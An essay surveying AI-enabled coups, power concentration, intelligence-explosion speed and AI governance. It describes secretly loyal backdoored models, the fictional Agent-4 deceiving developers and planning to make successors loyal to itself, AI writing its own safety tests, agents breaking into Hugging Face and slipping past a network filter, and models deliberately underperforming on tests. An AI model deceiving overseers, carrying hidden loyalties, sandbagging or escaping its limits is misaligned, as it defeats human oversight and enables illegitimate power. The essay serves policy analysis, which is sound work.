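Anyone who has seized a country has needed soldiers willing to fire and officials willing to carry out orders, any of whom could refuse or warn somebody. Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need for human help.

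A rough calculation shows how much protection comes from needing many people. Suppose each person in a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it, whatever the others do. A plot that needs ten people has about a 90% chance of staying secret, while one that needs a thousand has about one chance in 23,000. If AI systems could do the work of 990 of those thousand people, the chance of secrecy would rise to about 90%.

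*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario, describes how someone might use AI to seize power. The simplest way is a military coup. Once an army of drones and robots is stronger than the human army, whoever controls it can take power without the support of human soldiers. No country has such an army yet, but someone could also use AI to gain power through politics, by replacing subordinates with loyal AI systems and getting better strategic advice than any opponent. The same AI might give those opponents advice that seemed helpful but served its owner.

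The plotters would first have to control the AI systems. A few people at an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. If that model helped to build its successors, it could make them loyal in the same way, and eventually ministries and armies would be using systems secretly loyal to those few people. A chief executive might not have to hide anything at first. If the company's rules require its AI systems to obey him, he could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. *AI 2027* says this probably wouldn't be illegal.

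*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers forbid their systems to help with coups, test whether the systems comply, and check them for secret loyalties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and avoid merging AI projects into one unless necessary to reduce other risks. *AI 2027* suggests training military systems to follow their best interpretation of the law in a constitutional crisis, or to stay out of it. It also suggests that people use especially powerful capabilities only while many others watch with the help of their own AI systems.

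Some of these safeguards require AI systems to disobey. A system that refuses unlawful orders is less useful to a dictator, but it has to judge for itself what the law means. People who mainly fear an AI takeover might want AI systems to do whatever the lawful authorities tell them, while those who mainly fear a human takeover would want the systems to refuse if those authorities abused their position. The two aims conflict less if refusing only means doing nothing. A system could decline to help with a coup but still let people switch it off or correct it, although the plotters could then try to alter it so that it helps them.

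Other safeguards work against both kinds of takeover. If researchers can read a system's reasoning well enough to notice that it has its own aims, they can probably also notice if it is secretly working for the chief executive. That protects the public as long as the chief executive doesn't choose the researchers.

### A committee in control

*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, AI systems kill everyone. In the other, called the "slowdown", people stay in control, but very few of them have any say.

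The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose best AI system, Agent-4, may be deceiving its developers. After a whistleblower goes to the press, the government sets up a committee of company leaders and officials, which votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers then find that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries it planned to use to make the next system loyal to itself. They shut it down and start building systems whose reasoning people can read.

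OpenBrain loses its lead over its Chinese rival because of the slowdown. To protect the company's position, the President uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. Some of the other companies' leaders join the committee, which now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. In this story, caution leads directly to the concentration of power, because the government makes up for the delay by eliminating OpenBrain's domestic competitors.

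All the committee's members must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI systems' goals. Every member can read everyone else's conversations with the systems, so nobody can secretly ask for help plotting against a colleague. These sensible rules protect the members from one another, but the public can't see the conversations or vote on the goals.

Before the 2028 presidential election, the committee agrees to give both major parties the same access to AI advice. Some members do this on principle, and others because they fear someone will tell the press if they don't. The opposition candidate says Congress should control the AI. The Vice President replies that Congress is too slow, and he wins the election.

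By then the committee has less control than it appears to. Almost half a million superhuman AI researchers are working at 40 times human speed, and AI systems have written most of the tests meant to show that they are safe. The committee makes the decisions and the systems appear to obey, but none of its members can tell whether the tests are any good.

The story leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power. Members who favour democracy might alert Congress, and if the committee were divided, the AI systems wouldn't all be working for one side. Power might then pass to Congress, where more people would probably care about outsiders, and perhaps then to the public. But other members might be ambitious, or might fear that a more open government would discover their past crimes. Their AI could also give them a bloodless way to take over with very little risk of failure. The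 scenario's summary is more definite and labels this outcome a "committee takeover".

A story can't show how likely any of this is, although the authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to write this one. They don't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan, and they think it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. The story also has one dominant American company, but several were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, as the AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), acknowledges. The follow-up gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only a month behind it. More rivals make it less likely that one company will dominate, but a government that slowed down by merging companies would remove those rivals.

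A slowdown doesn't have to involve a merger. Rodriguez and Cox describe the same team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which shows what the team thinks should happen. The United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and to verify that both sides comply. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade spent solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. Both scenarios involve human control and a slower pace, but in *Plan A* the leader can slow down without collecting everyone else's chips, because its main rival slows down too.

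### What a four-month lead is worth

Power also spreads when others can soon get similar technology. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. At the present pace of AI progress, people using open models are never very far behind.

A tenfold acceleration would change this even if the delay stayed the same because, as Ord warns, faster research makes any lead worth more. If the open developers' research sped up four months after the leader's, the leader would by then have made what used to be 40 months of progress. The open developers would stay that far behind for as long as both continued at the new speed. Forty months separate GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, from the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

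| Speed of progress | What a four-month delay is worth | Delay that would keep the present gap |
|---|---|---|
| **As now** | 4 months of progress | 4 months |
| **Twice as fast** | 8 months | 2 months |
| **Ten times as fast** | 3 years and 4 months | 12 days |
| **Fifty times as fast** | More than 16 years | Less than 3 days |

METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the second row already applies to Anthropic if its competitors haven't sped up too. The last row uses the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research with Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

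The real gap could be larger. Outsiders can usually compare only released models, so if a company used its best model internally for three months before releasing it, the true delay would be seven months. At ten times the speed, that is nearly six years of progress. Followers may also have fewer chips. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese company has half as much computing power as OpenBrain and is two months behind. AI makes its research ten times faster and OpenBrain's 25 times faster, so the gap grows by 15 months of ordinary research every month.

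The leader's advantage could also be smaller. Researchers change jobs, companies publish some of their methods, and a follower can avoid a lot of trial and error by studying a released model. An explosion might also run into physical limits after a few months. The followers would then reach the same limits four months later, and the leader's advantage would disappear unless the leader had already used it to do something permanent.

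A leader that wanted to rule would therefore have to act during those months, perhaps by disabling its competitors' data centres. According to Chan and colleagues, the existing checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A lead worth 40 months might not let a leader do that in every field, but they think a state could turn even a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

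### The danger of sharing everything

Publishing every model immediately might protect people from a monopoly better than publishing after a short delay, but it would also give everyone the dangerous capabilities. A company can cut off a customer who uses its servers to design a virus, but it can't take back a model that he has downloaded.

Suppose each holder of an AI system has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The yearly risk is 0.1% if one company has the system, about 1% if ten institutions have it, and 63% if a thousand groups have it. A popular open model has far more users than that, though few would have the skill or the wish to do such harm.

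Sharing some capabilities increases the danger more than sharing others. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in computer security, because both are mostly digital. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, deliver and inject each dose of vaccine. Chan and colleagues also think sharing technology could help preserve checks on power, and that progress in areas where defence has the advantage could make the world more stable. There is therefore a good case for giving everyone tools that find and repair software faults, but not tools that design viruses.

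Adding holders affects the two dangers differently. Moving from one holder to ten does a lot to prevent a monopoly, especially if the ten include courts, opposition parties and other countries. Moving from ten to a thousand probably adds much less protection, but it accounts for nearly all of the 63% in the example. This favours sharing the most powerful systems with a limited number of independent institutions, which could use them on monitored servers instead of downloading them. But somebody has to choose those institutions, and a leader who wanted to keep power would choose ones run by allies.

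Faster progress makes the choice harder. At present, the four-month delay is short enough to keep the leader from getting too far ahead, and it gives defenders four months to prepare before a new capability becomes available to everyone. If progress were ten times as fast, the same delay would still give defenders four months, but the leader would be ahead by more than three years of progress at today's pace. Cutting the delay to 12 days would restore the balance of power but leave defenders only 12 days to prepare. A slower explosion would therefore reduce both dangers, if the method of slowing it didn't put all the chips in one place.

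### Many agents, few owners

Some researchers think all this focuses too much on a single leader. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who work with a research team at Google, make this case in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*. They expect the explosion to involve eight billion people and hundreds of billions of AI agents, with intelligence "growing like a city", and they reject the picture of one mind improving itself until it surpasses everyone.

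They base this partly on history, arguing that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together rather than from better individual brains. Language let people build on what their ancestors had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what none of their members could do alone. Sumerian grain accounting worked even though a scribe who kept the accounts didn't understand what the whole system did for the economy.

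They also cite their research on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Like a group discussion, this writing contains disagreements, questions about earlier steps and reconciliations of different points of view. Strengthening this internal conversation made the models more accurate. Other models developed more of it even when training rewarded only correct answers.

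This is evidence about how AI systems think, but it is weak evidence about who will control them. An argument inside one model doesn't give anybody outside the company a say, and neither do large numbers of agents. The 1,200 agents that shared a message board in July worked together in ways nobody had planned, but they all ran on behalf of one company, which could have switched them off. A billion agents in one company's data centres might be as varied as the population of a city and still be under that company's control.

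The essay is more useful on what to build. Evans and colleagues compare present alignment methods to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that this can work for billions of agents. Human societies use institutions that can work without everyone being good. A court works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. Evans and colleagues propose similar institutions made up of people and AI systems, on the principle that "Power must check power", because no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. For example, a labour department's AI could examine a company's hiring software for discrimination, and an AI working for the courts could check whether the executive branch's risk assessments were constitutional.

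*AI 2027*'s committee fails by this standard because its members regulate themselves. At the start of the story, when the other American companies still had chips of their own, one person or group could have done much better by asking a few outside bodies to run their own AI systems and inspect the committee's records.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, take the idea further by treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside people, the state and businesses. They want the law to make each of the four limit the others. They claim that AI systems already make decisions with large effects on society, not that the systems are persons. But if the law treats an AI system as a separate power, its owner may more easily avoid blame for what it does. The proposals also assume a liberal democracy with a market economy, so they don't cover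 China or the Gulf monarchies, which a full-stack explosion would favour.

These checks need more than one AI supplier. If the labour department, the courts and the company they are investigating all use models from the same developer, a single secret loyalty could disable every check at once. Today, several suppliers could provide comparable systems. If a software explosion left one company 40 months ahead, a court would have to choose between that company's model, which it might be unable to check, and one more than three years behind.

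## Whether society can adapt in time

A company could fully control its own intelligence explosion and still move too fast for the rest of society to adapt. Courts and regulators can check AI companies only if they can keep up. Hospitals, schools and armies would also have to adjust to whatever the new systems made possible.

### A century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and about 200 days later somebody tests an atomic bomb. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929, and thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year.

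If the Cuban Missile Crisis had been compressed from 13 days into 31 hours, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that the Americans would have chosen a very different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

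During an intelligence explosion, people would still think and talk at the old speed, and many institutions would keep their old schedules. This differs from a world where people's thoughts sped up too and the same events just happened faster. In a second version of the experiment, technology therefore takes the full century to advance, but people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse also give the real example of the American drug regulator, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

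They expect something like this acceleration because AI's research effort is growing much faster than people's. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, while AI's research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. This is because each year the same chips can run about ten times as many equally capable systems, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run them. Once the two efforts are equal, the total will grow at nearly the AI rate.

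They calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to double roughly every year, growing about a thousandfold. Tenfold growth wouldn't be enough, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work, so a hundred times as many might achieve only about 30 times as much in a year. Even in their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years, enough for more than 300 years' worth of progress.

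The thousandfold estimate leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments, which is a large part of research. To allow for that, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth to ten-thousandfold, and they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. The decade would begin soon, perhaps a few years, after AI matched human researchers.

Chan and colleagues are less sure. They think even AI that surpasses people at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. The average pace of progress is also a poor guide to how hard the decade would be to live through. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's measure, a century's worth of progress could come mostly from fields such as mathematics and computer science, while medicine made no progress. Society could probably cope with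 a century's worth of new theorems more easily than with as much progress in weapons.

### What can wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important problems of such a decade "grand challenges". These include takeovers, lock-in, digital minds, the ownership of space and new weapons. One large aircraft hangar could hold a deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. Public debate could suffer too, because AI could produce persuasive arguments for any falsehood, and people who knew this might stop listening to good arguments as well. Even wealth is a challenge, because society could fail to share it.

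MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems besides alignment need work now. Someone could object that people can ask an aligned superintelligence to solve everything else, and that no other preparation will matter if a misaligned one takes over. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, there is little point in spending years searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon search much faster.

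| Challenge | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Nanotechnology, and technology that changes what people want** | Mostly | Both will probably arrive late, when superintelligence can help |
| **Engineered viruses and other new weapons** | No | They could arrive before superintelligence does |
| **Damage to public debate** | No | AI may be able to confuse people before it can help them govern the problem |
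| **A human takeover** | No | Less advanced AI may be enough, and the winners would control any later superintelligence |
| **The ownership of space** | No | Governments may soon agree on rules that last for decades |
| **The treatment of digital minds** | No | Early decisions could have lasting effects |

Some opportunities disappear before superintelligence arrives. The last major treaty on outer space has lasted almost 60 years with little change, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected important new agreements by about 2027. AI researchers can refuse to work for a company that behaves dangerously, but they lose that leverage once AI can do their jobs. Elections and treaties follow their own timetables, so whoever is in office when the explosion begins may still be there when it ends.

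People could also postpone some challenges until more advanced AI could help with them. For example, governments could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system until superintelligence could advise them on how to divide up the stars.

The case for early preparation is weaker when nobody knows what to prepare for. An official in 1925 preparing for the next century might have built stronger fortresses but would hardly have thought of computer viruses. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that people couldn't have foreseen many of that century's challenges. They therefore favour preparations that would help with almost any challenge, such as better ways of making decisions, and specific measures that seem useful in many possible futures.

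### When defence is slower than attack

Faster AI could help attackers and defenders equally and still leave people less safe. Suppose cases in an epidemic double every five days, so that a hundred cases become about a hundred million in 100 days. Suppose also that scientists need two months to design a vaccine, and that factories and clinics then need six months to protect most of the population. If AI cuts the design time to a day, most people are protected after about six months instead of eight, which is still much too late.

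Attackers and defenders are more evenly matched in computer security, but Chan and colleagues note that human procedures could still slow the defenders. Suppose a hospital installs software updates once a month. That is fast enough if attackers need 60 days to exploit a newly published fault. But if AI lets them exploit it within an hour, the hospital may remain vulnerable for a month, even if AI also writes the repair within that hour. The hospital could let an AI system install every repair immediately, but then it would have to trust that system with its computers.

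The order in which new abilities arrive also matters. AI that can help design viruses will be more dangerous if it appears before developers can reliably stop people from misusing it. Some weapons favour the attacker however fast AI advances. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, defending against a drone swarm now costs far more than making and flying one.

Governments can prepare some defences without knowing exactly what the attack will be. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment, tracking new pathogens, and installing far-ultraviolet lamps in indoor spaces. These would help against many viruses, including ones nobody has designed yet. Governments could start now, whichever path AI development takes, and each year of preparation would reduce their need for a slow explosion.

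### How quickly governments act

Recent laws show how long institutions take to adapt. The European Union's AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in hiring, lending, education and policing. These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. They will now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

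Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up the authorities they needed. The postponement itself took eight months. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

Illinois passed its law much faster. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to a Digital Policy Alert timeline, senators replaced the entire text of a bill about predatory loans with the AI law and passed it on 21 May, less than seven weeks before the governor signed it. But *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (Illinois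 Senate GOP, 2026) says the audits don't begin until 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the signing.

AI could change a great deal in 18 months. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete by how long a human expert would need. Chan and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If it doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in 18 months. At that rate, AI that could complete a day's work when the governor signed the law could complete about a month's work by the time the audits began.

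| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU duties for stand-alone systems: 16 months late** | 5-fold | 16-fold | 40-fold |
| **Illinois audits: 18 months after signature** | 6-fold | 23-fold | 64-fold |
| **EU duties for AI in products: 24 months late** | 11-fold | 64-fold | 256-fold |

This comparison shows that inspectors could begin their work on systems very different from those legislators had in mind, although the recent trend may not continue. A 23-fold increase in task length also wouldn't make AI 23 times as intelligent, useful or dangerous. The tasks are mostly well-defined computer work, and METR counts a length as within a system's reach if the system succeeds about half the time. An employer would want much better odds before handing over a month's work. Chan and colleagues also warn that success on tests doesn't always make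 people more productive.

A limit on AI systems above a certain size can quickly go out of date, but a duty to report accidents doesn't. The Illinois law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the delay comes from setting up an institution to receive such reports, and once it exists, the government can learn about a problem within days.

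Some rules also take little preparation. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes new EU bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The regulation that added these bans to the AI Act also postponed the high-risk duties, but the bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the regulation took effect. Governments can probably act fastest when nearly everyone agrees that something is wrong. They can't count on such agreement about an intelligence explosion, because it could lead to cures for diseases as well as disasters.

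Even laws passed in time may fail to cover an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify what companies must report. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring developers to regularly summarize the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models.

### Whether slow adoption gives society time

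AI changes most people's lives only when somebody puts it to use, which can take much longer than inventing it. A bank has to connect a new system to its records, train its staff and satisfy its regulator. A drug has to go through trials however quickly AI designed it. If this is the usual pattern, laboratories could produce several generations of AI in a year and everyone else would still have years to adjust.

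There is some evidence that people adapt slowly to AI even when they have strong reasons to hurry. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, engineers had orders to double their output with AI, and it still took them ten months to come close. Governments have been slower. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. AI may also surpass people in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it does so in general. Chan and colleagues say this would give society more time to respond.

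But an intelligence explosion could happen before banks and ministries adapt, because an AI company can put an improved system to work on its own research almost at once. An attacker needs only one copy of a dangerous system, while thousands of hospitals have to adopt the defence. Countries that adapt slowly could also fall behind their competitors. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if one country waived its planning rules and let robots build factories as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry.

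Slow adoption can also make the eventual change more abrupt. Suppose a hospital takes three years to choose, test and install an AI system. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow about 500-fold in that time. The hospital can then either install a system that is badly out of date or make nine doublings' worth of changes at once.

Organisations also do not always decide when they start using AI. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) advises employers to find out which AI systems their organisations already use, which suggests that managers do not always know.

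Slow adoption is therefore more reassuring about jobs and public services than about weapons or AI research. There is good reason to expect some warning before mass unemployment, but much less reason to expect it before an engineered virus is released.

### What extra time is worth

Slowing down helps only if people use the extra time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes this complaint about the EU's postponement of the AI Act's deadlines. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gave itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of companies, and wanted the EU to fix it. Because delaying a bad rule doesn't improve it, someone who thought the Act was too weak could make the same complaint.

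The EU has used at least some of the time. Germany now has its enforcement framework, with the Federal Network Agency as the central supervisor, according to Legal 500. Other countries were still setting up their authorities in October 2026, according to the legal consultant Andres Ojaver in Report.az's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026). The new dates are fixed regardless of when the technical standards are ready, which gives everyone a reason to hurry but means the duties could begin before the standards exist.

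How far regulators fall behind technology depends heavily on when they start work. Suppose they need 18 months to set up audits, and technology is about to start advancing ten times as fast. If they begin when the acceleration does, 15 years' worth of ordinary progress will happen before the first audit. Halving the speed reduces this to seven and a half years. If the regulators start now, delaying the acceleration by a year reduces it to five, and delaying it by two years lets them finish before it begins. But if they wait until the acceleration begins, even a two-year delay leaves them 15 years behind.

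A delay is most useful for work that people do once, such as founding an agency or building a stockpile. A slower pace is better for work they have to repeat, such as testing each new model, because it keeps giving them extra time after a head start would have run out.

The recent laws suggest that the extra year or two Amodei wants might be enough for a country to put basic checks in place at home, but would leave little time to agree on much with its rivals. In one year, a determined legislature could pass a law and begin collecting reports of accidents. Ministries could write and practise emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control, as Chan and colleagues recommend. In two years, a government could complete a first round of audits like those in Illinois. A major treaty might well take longer, and so would training enough experts to staff the new agencies.

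People also have to recognise when the time for preparation is over. If each advance in AI is modest, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something serious has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest choosing a trigger in advance, such as when AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. The trigger would need a careful definition. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development, which is about halfway to the trigger, but it led or collaborated on more than 90%, and by that measure AI had passed the trigger long before.

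### AI tools for slow institutions

Institutions could also use AI to work faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start building tools that check claims as people make them, forecast the effects of a policy and explain difficult subjects to politicians. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. To negotiate a treaty, two countries could let AI delegates discuss their secrets, report only the agreement they reached, and then forget everything else.

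Officials would first need to be able to use such tools. Before a crisis, governments could revise their purchasing rules, make confidentiality agreements with AI companies and train staff. MacAskill and Moorhouse think getting good AI advice even a few months earlier might be enormously useful, because so much would happen in those months.

Good advice isn't enough if leaders ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials already choose advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology. Officials could choose AI systems for the same reasons, especially if developers make systems that flatter their users. An official who approved whatever the AI proposed would decide very quickly but, like an engineer who approves code without reading it, wouldn't be checking what they approved.

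AI would speed up some parts of government much more than others. Suppose a new regulation takes a year, with four months for research and drafting and eight for consultation, debate and voting. If AI did the research and drafting instantly, the regulation would still take eight months. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI helped people find common ground in political discussions, so some debates might become shorter. But companies and campaigners could use AI to submit thousands of detailed objections.

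Some delays exist to let people take part. A regulator could cut the notice for a public meeting from 15 days to one, but fewer people would hear about the meeting, and those who came would have had less time to form an opinion.

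## Who could govern the process

To govern an intelligence explosion, somebody has to see what is happening inside the AI companies, decide what to allow, and enforce that decision. Nobody can do all of this today. The companies see the most, governments have the most power to enforce, and no one has authority over every project in the world.

| | What they can see | What they can decide | What they can enforce |
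|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Nearly everything in their own laboratories, little in anyone else's | Whether to train, use or release their own systems | A halt to their own work within hours, but not to a rival's |
| **A national government** | What companies report and inspectors find | Rules for every company on its territory | Fines, court orders and cuts to chips or electricity, but only at home |
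| **A group of states** | What members let each other inspect | Shared limits, if the members agree | Trade restrictions, threats or sabotage |
| **An international body** | What its members open to it | Whatever its founding treaty allows | Very little without its members' help |
| **AI systems** | Potentially every action as it happens | Whatever people hand over to them | An almost instant stop, if people can trust them to order one |

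### What the pauses of 2026 show

AI companies paused some of their own work several times in 2026. On 18 August, four weeks after concluding that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, says the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

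OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent a question to a chatbot outside the company. OpenAI stopped the run and, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

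These decisions delayed the companies' work, and they took effect much faster than any law could. But the companies made them after security incidents or worrying test results. It is easier to tell investors that work has stopped because something went wrong than that it must slow down because it is going so well. METR's October assessment found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, although Amodei had called for a slower pace the previous month. OpenAI also decided for itself what to pause, and it will decide which safeguards are good enough.

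A promise made in advance should limit a company's choices, but the company can change the promise. Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped it and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change is defensible, because a company that pauses while level with its rivals may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the policy now restrains Anthropic least in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

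Amodei wants to give outsiders, called embedded evaluators, lasting access to companies' work, which would at least let other people see what is going on. Anthropic committed to this on its own in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. METR's researchers had such access at Anthropic for eleven weeks and measured an acceleration that the public couldn't see, but they had no power to slow it down. Chan and colleagues compare embedded auditors with the American agencies that supervise nuclear plants and banks. A nuclear inspector's agency can order a plant to shut down, which gives the operator a reason to listen to the inspector.

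### What a government could require

The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so the government couldn't use it to punish a company that dismissed its auditor.

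Governments can act forcefully. *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* discusses a foreign government's order that shut off Anthropic's AI, and concludes that the country that controls a model can shut it off without any host country being able to override the decision. This power is of little use against an intelligence explosion if officials don't know when to use it. The most capable systems may work inside a company for months before anyone outside can use them, so a rule that applies only at release would come too late.

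Chan and colleagues begin with reporting. They want governments to consider requiring companies to tell officials and outside auditors how they divide their research spending among people, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers. Economists need these figures to estimate the returns to research effort. Companies would also report how much of the research AI contributes and how quickly their algorithms are improving. If AI's share rose from 30% to 70% in one quarter, and the time it takes to double training efficiency fell from four months to two, a regulator would have good reason to send inspectors, though neither figure would prove that an explosion had begun. Companies would also report incidents and explain how they decide to use a new system more widely in their own research.

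Chan and colleagues also suggest conditions that a company would have to meet before continuing, such as adequate monitoring, wider consultation or a limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Such a limit needs a measure that both sides accept. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, so a company accused of going twice as fast as the law allowed could probably find a reasonable method that put it within the limit. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test that decides whether its developer may continue.

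A limit on computing power would be easier to check. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, suggested that companies might have to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. A company that now used half its chips for research would lose 60% of its research computing. Inspectors would have to make sure that the customers were real, because a company could set up a subsidiary to buy AI services and use them for research.

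In an emergency, a government might want to stop automated research without switching off the AI that a hospital uses. Chan and colleagues propose working out with data centre operators how to pause particular research workloads. They also suggest requiring companies to run some systems on networks with no outside connection. Both measures need preparation, since an operator can't pause only the research if it doesn't know which chips are running it.

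These powers could be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research everywhere except at a favoured company. An official could do this without breaking any rule, by approving one company's safety plan in a day and asking the others for more documents. Published criteria, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal would help, but an appeal that takes a year would come too late if the explosion lasts ten months.

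### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

A national rule doesn't bind a rival country. A 10 September column in *Jewish World Review* reported that the United States and China had agreed to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping later that month, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November.

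Brookings recommends that each side use such talks to describe the risks it sees and what it is doing about them, rather than to negotiate. Neither would make its safety measures depend on the other's. This "parallel" approach can survive a lot of distrust because neither side has to give anything up. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two countries discuss how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix its weaknesses. It also calls for clear limits on what the countries share.

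An exchange like this could help each government understand what the other fears, and perhaps stop an accident from looking like an attack, but it couldn't slow anyone down. Lawfare describes a far more ambitious idea, a joint laboratory called OpenSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into it, and each would get its own version of the same model and about half the computing power for running it. Each government could then see what the other was building, but the laboratory would also be very well placed to start an intelligence explosion of its own.

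### Counting chips and checking ideas

Two countries that distrust each other can agree to slow down only if each can check what the other is doing. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds verification workable for some agreements but much harder for others, such as detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons. Verification also requires each country to open some of its most valuable facilities to foreigners. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty for a halt, concedes that verification could leak sensitive information, and that the treaty would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

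Large data centres are the easiest thing to check. They are visible from space and use enormous amounts of electricity. Only a few factories make the chips they use, and those factories buy their most advanced machines from a single Dutch company. Algorithms are harder to check, because a better one may be only a few pages long and a researcher can memorise the main idea and take it to another country.

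Inspectors could still restrict software research indirectly by controlling the chips used for experiments. How well this works depends on how many chips the research needs. Suppose a country has the equivalent of ten million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them. The missing 100,000 would be too few to match the largest training runs. But if researchers can learn what they need from experiments on 1,000 chips, the country could run a hundred secret experiments at once.

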